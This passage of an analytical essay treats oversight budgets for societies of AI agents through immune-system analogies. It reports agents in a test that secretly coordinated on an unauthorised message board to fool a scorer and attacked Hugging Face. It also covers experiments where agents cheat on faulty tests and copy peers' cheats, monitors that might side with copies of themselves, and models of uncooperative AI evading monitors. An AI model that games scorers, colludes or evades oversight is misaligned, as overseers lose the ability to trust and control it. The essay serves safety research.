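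With the threshold right, the society can compare what it spends on detection with what it loses to false alarms. It needs an estimate of β, which it can get by running the monitor at two budgets and measuring γ at each. A single measurement is enough to estimate γ at one budget, since

γ = −ln(*m*)/*f*

If doubling the spending raises γ from 300 to 420, β is about 0.5, and the best amount to spend is about half the loss from false alarms. A large loss from false alarms can therefore be a sign that a society spends too little on its detectors.

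Both checks need a miss rate, which can't be calculated from records of caught cases alone. Overseers can estimate it by planting test cases that the monitor can't distinguish from ordinary work. If a monitor misses 5 of 100 planted cases, its true miss rate is probably between 2% and 11%. The tests should also include harmless cases. In *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, Han, Yan and Zhang (2026) planted errors beside matched harmless actions and found that monitors reviewing more actions at a time caught more errors mainly because they rejected more of everything.

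A probe can score well overall and still be useless as an alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a probe that gave harmful attempts a higher score than harmless ones about 92% of the time. With its threshold set for a false-alarm rate of 5%, the probe caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. The forum post *PSA* recommends reporting the share of harmful cases caught at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. These three points also test the model, because they should all give roughly the same γ.

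Setting a limit on false alarms also requires enough test cases. Gao calculates that at least 59 independent harmless cases are needed to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is no higher than 5%. By the same formula, a 1% limit requires 299. Each case should be a whole task, because false alarms add up over a task's many checks. Even a carefully set threshold can fail on new work. In Gao's tests, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19–20%.

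Some signs of a wrongly sized budget need no formula.

| Signs of too much oversight | Signs of too little oversight |
|---|---|
| Spending on detection is well above β times the false-alarm loss | Spending on detection is well below β times the false-alarm loss |
| Extra spending no longer improves results on planted cases | A modest increase in spending clearly improves results on planted cases |
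| Low-stakes, reversible actions get elaborate review | Agents that could do great damage get the same checks as the rest |
| Monitors keep rechecking work that has long been reliable | Flagged cases wait so long that the harm is done before anyone looks |
| Spending is near or above the whole loss expected without oversight | Victims or chance discoveries reveal most of the harm |

If a society shows signs from both columns at once, it should move resources before adding any. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends putting review where it improves results most, since a reviewer who rechecks a reliable piece of software has less time for a fragile one. The table doesn't list a low number of catches as a sign, because the monitor may simply be deterring misconduct.

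Budgets also tend to be too small when the people who set them do not pay for the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that if companies bear none of the losses from unchecked failures, they will cut spending on verification to the minimum. A society should distrust a budget that a company sets for itself, even if it passes every check based on the company's own losses.

But making every company verify more may not be enough. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies whose AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to tasks that only make them look successful. Diversion by any company's agents raises the risk of a loss to all of the companies. If they all verify more, more computing power goes into useful work, and greater competition for workers raises wages. Higher wages make useful work by AI less profitable and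 give the agents more reason to divert. This partly cancels the benefit, and people may end up no better off. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still help, because it reduces diversion without reducing useful production.

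## Whether the biological guidance carries over to AI

The threshold formula in the worked example comes from Metcalf and Graham, who wrote it for animals. A society of AI agents has different goals from an animal, and its monitors have a different relationship with the agents they watch, so only some of the biological guidance applies to it.

### What natural selection optimises

Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, even at the expense of individuals. If a gene variant kills 10% of its carriers each year but gives the survivors 20% more offspring, it will spread, because carriers still leave 8% more offspring on average (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). A species can lose those carriers because its other members live on, but a civilization that accepted the same yearly risk to its own survival would have no others to replace it and only about a 35% chance of lasting ten years.

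But the formulas do not depend on this goal. They minimise a sum of losses, and a society can substitute its own losses for an animal's. It can also cap the chance of ruin, as in the worked example, instead of minimising the average loss.

The losses of those who are wrongly restrained are harder to account for. The thymus destroys over 95% of developing T cells, and nobody thinks this wrongs the cells. A society might owe something to AI agents that it shuts down by mistake, although it is unsettled whether such agents have morally significant interests. It certainly owes something to people whose work depended on those agents.

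One way to count these interests is to give false alarms more weight. In the worked example, quadrupling that weight nearly doubled the optimal spending on detection and cut the share of harmless tasks flagged from about 1% to about 0.5%. Caring more about those wrongly restrained is therefore a reason to buy better detectors, and may not be a reason to spend less on oversight.

Adding up the losses is still not enough, because the total can look small even when a few individuals bear nearly all of it, as in Bostrom's example of a hundred innocent people imprisoned for every plotter. A society that objects to such results needs limits that apply whatever the total, such as a maximum false-alarm rate for each group of agents or users. It also needs to compensate those it harms.

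### Defences built for past conditions

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped in the conditions where it evolved does harm in new ones. The main genetic risk factor for coeliac disease may be an example. Akbari and colleagues suspect that it spread because it protected people against an infection. If so, people who are no longer exposed to that infection carry the risk of disease without the benefit.

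An observed level of defence may be wrong even for the conditions that produced it. Selection can only work with the mutations that happen to arise, and in Aldakak and colleagues' model it settles on a sensitivity that maximises the number of infected hosts. Levels also seem to vary within a species, so there is no single level to copy. Shuar children appear to spend considerably more energy on immunity than children in the United States.

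Biology offers better evidence about how defence should change as attacks become more frequent than about how much defence is needed. Guard bees become stricter as robbing increases, and wild parsnip keeps constant defences only where insects often attack. Both results match models that use only the frequency of attack and the losses from each response, so the same direction of change should hold for AI agents even where the amounts differ.

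A society can also correct a mismatch faster than evolution can, since it can change a threshold in an afternoon. But it has less experience to draw on. Animals' current defences survived millions of years of real attacks, whereas a new AI monitor may have faced only the tests its designers thought of.

### Whose side the monitors are on

Immune cells descend from the same fertilised egg as the cells they protect, and they normally die with the body. This gives them a common interest in the body's survival, so a T cell that spares a tumour gains nothing lasting from it. AI monitors have no such built-in stake in their society. Common origin may be a reason to distrust an AI monitor, because a copy of the agent it watches may share the agent's flaws and may even side with the agent against its overseers.

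The body's guarantee is weaker than it seems, though. Leukaemias and lymphomas are cancers of blood and immune cells, so the body has to monitor its immune cells too. A society also has more choice over its monitors than a body does. It can use a model from a different developer, run it on separate computers, and give it credentials that expire.

Overseers could also test a monitor for favouritism by showing it the same planted misconduct, attributed half the time to a copy of itself and half the time to an unrelated model, and comparing the miss rates. Telling a miss rate of 10% from one of 5% would take roughly 430 cases of each kind.

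Using several monitors helps less if they influence one another. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, asked large populations of AI agents to recommend unfamiliar songs. Some agents could see how many recommendations each song already had. Their choices snowballed into extreme, unpredictable results that increasingly departed from the songs' own appeal. The populations were generally far more prone to herding than people and less able to correct themselves.

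Judging songs differs from judging misconduct, but the result is a warning for designs such as ALIGN's, in which monitors settle hard cases by a rapid vote. Each monitor should record its verdict before seeing the others'.

### Many agents misbehaving at once

The worked example treats harmful tasks as separate events. But in July 2026, many AI agents misbehaved together during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills. The test involved tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to join an attack on Hugging Face.

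The agents shared the aim of finding a general way to fool the automated scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had a task that the test's developers had unintentionally made impossible. Some agents risked their own scores on experiments to gather information for the group.

The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents running. That share understates the danger, because together they achieved things none of them could have achieved alone.

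Correlation also changes how much capacity investigators need. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of misbehaving each day, so 10 misbehave on average, and the society can investigate 50 cases a day. If the agents act independently, the chance of more than 25 cases in a day is below 1 in 50,000, so half the capacity would be enough. If instead there is a 1% chance each day that all 1,000 misbehave together, the average is still 10 a day, but investigators can reach only 50 of the 1,000 cases when it happens, so 95% of the misconduct goes uninvestigated.

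Infections are correlated too, and the body responds by multiplying the few cells that recognise the microbe. An AI society could similarly move computers from ordinary work to investigation in an emergency. It could then keep its average oversight share low, provided it had practised the switch and the suspected agents did not control it.

It is unclear how much the agents in the July incident led one another to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring how to cheat. An agent with no interest in cheating would probably never have seen the board, which may also explain why there is no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

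### How cheating spreads

Vaid tested the influence of other agents directly. Agents received programming problems that no honest solution could pass because one test was faulty, and a rule forbade them to get round the tests. They could also read a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labelled as accepted or rejected. The share of agents that cheated was 4% when the record contained only honest work and 94% when it showed an accepted cheat.

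Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of the 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In networks where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, compared with 12% at that point in networks where honest agents posted warnings.

Early warnings worked much better than late ones. In small teams with one cheater and no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, so an AI society should be slow to mark work as accepted.

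*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between starting misconduct and continuing it. In 20 test scenarios, four AI systems took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal runs, but in 40–95% of runs where they inherited unfinished harmful work. The researchers put the inherited work into the agents' context, so the experiment does not show misconduct spreading on its own.

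Other results are more reassuring. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated on a second problem. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues bred ideas that persuade agents to pass them on in *Mind Viruses* (2026). Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, newer and more capable models mostly resisted them, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues judge the risk to be real but currently limited.

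### Herd immunity

Epidemiologists summarise spread with the reproduction number *R*, the average number of new infections that each infection causes. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents as

*R* = *kp*

where *k* is the number of agents that read each message and *p* is the probability that a reader adopts the harmful behaviour and passes it on. If 1,000 agents read every message and 1% of them do so, *R* is 10. If the society splits the same agents into groups of 50 that cannot read one another's messages, *R* falls to about 0.5 and outbreaks die out, although no agent has become more trustworthy.

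A population has herd immunity when enough of its members are immune to keep *R* below 1. If each infection would cause *R*₀ others in a population with no immunity, then *R* falls to *R*₀(1 − *h*) when a fraction *h* is immune. Setting this equal to 1 gives the threshold

*h* = 1 − 1/*R*₀

*Herd immunity* (Ashby and Best, 2021) gives measles in the UK as an example. With an *R*₀ of about 15, the herd immunity threshold is 93%. Vaccination reached that level in 1992, and for the next ten years there were at most 500 cases a year, down from at least 200,000 before the vaccine. Uptake then fell to 80% by 2004 after false claims that the vaccine caused autism, and outbreaks returned.

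A monitor can do the same job as immunity if it removes harmful work before other agents see it. Suppose it misses a fraction *m* of cheats, and each missed cheat inspires *R* further attempts. The expected number of undetected cheats for each original attempt is

*m* + *m*²*R* + *m*³*R*² + … = *m*/(1 − *mR*)

In Vaid's networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated. With six neighbours each, that would give an *R* of 2.6. This is probably too high, since some of those agents had several cheating neighbours, and the overall share of cheaters grew only about 1.4-fold per round. With *R* at 2.6, a monitor that misses 10% of cheats lets through 0.14 cheats per original attempt, while one that misses 30% lets through about 1.4, ten times as many. A monitor that misses more than 38% cannot stop the outbreak.

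Cheating can spread even if a monitor catches and rejects every case, as long as other agents can still see the rejected cheats. If six agents saw each cheat and copied it at the 34% rate that Vaid found, each cheat would lead to about two more (*R* ≈ 2).

The comparison with vaccination fails in an important way because immunity may not last in AI agents. People who recover from measles are usually immune for life, but Wu and colleagues note that an agent that returns to safe behaviour may not be immune. Human populations also lose herd immunity gradually as children are born, whereas a society of AI agents could lose it much faster because it may start thousands of new sessions every minute. Protection therefore has to be in the models' training or standing instructions so that every new session inherits it.

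When people differ in susceptibility to an infection, some resist it. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that copies of one model lack this variation, so a message that works on one copy is likely to work on all of them.

### Why separate companies spend too little

Oversight that stops misconduct from spreading also protects outsiders, but whoever pays for it has little reason to count that benefit. In a hypothetical example, ten companies each run their own agents. An unmonitored company has a 20% chance of an incident that destroys 100 units of its own value, and its agents create a 10% chance of the same loss at each of the other nine. Monitoring its own agents removes both risks but does not protect the company from the others' agents.

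If nine of ten companies monitor, monitoring by the tenth saves that company 20 units and the other nine a total of 90. If monitoring costs 30, the tenth company will refuse to pay for it, although it would save society 110.

If monitoring costs 12 units, whether a company does it depends on what the others do. When all its neighbours monitor, monitoring its own agents is worth 20 units, so it will pay. When none of them do, it has only a 39% chance of escaping damage from their agents, so monitoring its own is worth only 7.7 units. Either every company therefore monitors and pays 12, or none does and each expects to lose 69. Requiring five companies to monitor would be enough to get the rest to do so, since monitoring would then be worth 13 units to each of them.

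Vaccination creates the opposite incentive. A vaccine protects people from infections that others carry, so each person gains less from vaccination as more people get vaccinated, and coverage tends to stall below the level that is best for everyone. Filters that block harmful instructions from other companies' agents would have the same weakness.

The cells of one body avoid these problems because they survive or die together. A society with a single oversight budget could also avoid them by counting all losses, no matter who bears them. A society of competing companies would need rules, liability for harm to outsiders, or subsidies.

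### When agents adapt faster than monitors

Microbes evolve far faster than animals, yet most animals survive them. Fruit of Preterition's *The Immune System as Anti-Optimizer* attributes this to the immune system's greater resources. The genome specifies the immune system once, but the immune system has whole organs, while each attacker is a single cell. The author admits to knowing little immunology. If the argument holds, AI monitors could control agents that adapt faster than they do, as long as the monitors had many more resources.

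Resources are only part of the explanation, because the immune system also adapts quickly, through evolution within the body. During an infection, B cells mutate their receptor genes, and the cells that bind the microbe best multiply. Even so, influenza changes its surface enough that people need new vaccines regularly. An AI agent may also be as large and capable as its monitor. A society can easily outspend one suspect, but not if a large fraction of its agents are suspects.

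EleutherAI, a research group, has modelled this race. The model divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Uncooperative work is work that a thorough later audit would flag, and that tends to produce successors with the same fault.

| Variable | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% at the start |
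| *h* | Human labour, as a multiple of AI labour | 5 at the start |
| *k* | Leakage: the fraction of human or cooperative effort that accidentally produces uncooperative AI | 0.062 |
| *r* | How well uncooperative labour reproduces itself, compared with cooperative labour | 1 |
| *b* | Problems that monitors have found but nobody has fixed | 22% of the total at the start |
| *s* | Problems found and fixed | 28% of the total at the start |
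| *e* | Problems that monitoring misses, including new ways to evade it | 50% of the total at the start |
| Fix rate | How fast known problems get fixed as AI labour grows | 1.27 |
| Evasion advantage | Evasion produced by a unit of uncooperative labour, compared with monitoring produced by a unit of cooperative labour | 2 |

Only fixed problems hold uncooperative labour back. If *O* is the fixed fraction, *s*/(*b* + *s* + *e*), the amount of new uncooperative labour is

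(1 − *O*)[*k*(1 − *q* + *h*) + *rq*]

and *q* moves towards this amount's share of all new labour. Uncovered problems accumulate in two ways. AI systems become more complex and harder to check as they grow, and uncooperative labour works on avoiding detection.

At the central values, the uncooperative share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour, and it settles near 25%. EleutherAI treats a share above 10% as high risk. Human labour dilutes the uncooperative share at first, but uncooperative labour reproduces itself in a growing part of the total as AI does more of the work.

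About three times as much monitoring, or fixing known problems about six times as fast, keeps the share below 10%. Solving the equations for a steady 10% shows that each works by raising the fixed fraction *O* from an initial 28% to about 39%. Faster fixing alone cannot bring the share below about 8%, because nobody can fix a problem that monitors have not found.

When EleutherAI drew the uncertain values at random, the share of resources spent on oversight stayed below 10% in 35% of cases. If observed misconduct was no higher than today's when AI labour matched human labour, 60% of cases ended well, compared with 29% if it was higher. But every path that ended well looked almost the same as one that ended badly, so a clean record could not prove that the society was safe.

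In this model, cooperative labour outnumbers uncooperative labour 19 to 1 at the start and still loses ground, so a large advantage in resources is not enough by itself. The outcome depends on how much of that advantage goes into finding and fixing problems, and on whether that effort keeps up as the systems grow more complex.

The central values are mostly informed guesses. EleutherAI has no strong reason to prefer an evasion advantage of 2 to one of 10. It errs in the other direction by treating all of today's misconduct as self-reproducing, when most of it is not. If only a tenth of it were self-reproducing, the uncooperative share would end up around 1.5%.

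The model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, so it can't be used to determine how much oversight is worthwhile. EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety, but the current amount is unmeasured, so the suggestion can't be converted into a share of resources.

### When the monitors become the danger

A large oversight apparatus is itself a target. HIV infects helper T cells, which direct much of the immune response, and uses them to make more virus. An attacker that took over a society's monitors could similarly hide its own agents and shut down everyone else's. The people in charge could also misuse the apparatus, as Bostrom feared a despot might. EleutherAI notes that being able to halt AI development completely would require concentrating enormous power in a regulator.

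The immune system limits this danger because it has no central controller. Each cell responds to local signals, other cells restrain it, and none of them can shut down the whole body. A society could likewise separate the power to read an agent's work from the power to stop the agent, limit how many agents any monitor can stop in an hour, and have a different group review what the monitors do. EleutherAI makes the related point that information can be shared widely even when control cannot. If many people could see that misconduct was rising, they could respond without a central authority.

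The immune system is decentralised, but HIV can defeat it by attacking one type of cell that the others depend on. Spreading power among a thousand copies of one AI monitor would leave the same weakness, because an attacker would only have to defeat one type of monitor.

The danger depends more on what monitors can do than on how many resources they use. A small team that can stop every agent is more dangerous than a vast system that can only read logs, although that system could still leak secrets. If each unit spent on monitoring brought an expected loss of half a unit from capture or misuse, the best spending on detection in the worked example would fall from 0.52% to 0.41% of output. If capture could end the society, expected loss would be the wrong measure, and a cap on the chance of ruin would have to cover the monitors as well as the agents.

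### Which lessons transfer

Some of the biological lessons follow from arithmetic that is the same for cells, bees or computer programs, so they apply to AI agents wherever the assumptions behind the arithmetic hold.

| Lesson | What has to be true of the AI society |
|---|---|
| When harm is rare, most alarms are false unless the detector is extremely specific | Nothing further |
| Respond more readily when threats are common or missing them is very harmful, and less readily when false alarms do more damage | The threshold itself has little effect on how common threats are |
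| Require a second signal before a severe response | The two signals fail for different reasons |
| Use constant defence against common threats and defence on demand against rare ones | A late response can still prevent most of the harm |
| Divide effort according to the square root of each threat's frequency times its severity | Harm grows in proportion to the time taken to find the threat |
| Keep each harmful act from inspiring more than one other | Overseers can measure how often agents copy one another |

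Some of the biological guidance rests on facts about organisms. The immune system's 1.6% of body weight, the 5–30% rise in resting energy use during an infection and the 10% of people with an autoimmune disease all depend on what cells need and which microbes are present. None of these figures is an estimate of how much an AI civilization should spend on oversight or of the side effects of that oversight. Immune cells work for the body's benefit because they share its genes, and lasting immunity after an infection depends on memory cells. An AI agent has no equivalent of memory cells unless someone builds one.

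The arithmetic of deterrence, which explains why egg-laying is unprofitable for a worker bee, carries over to AI, but only experiments on AI agents can show whether they respond to the same incentives.
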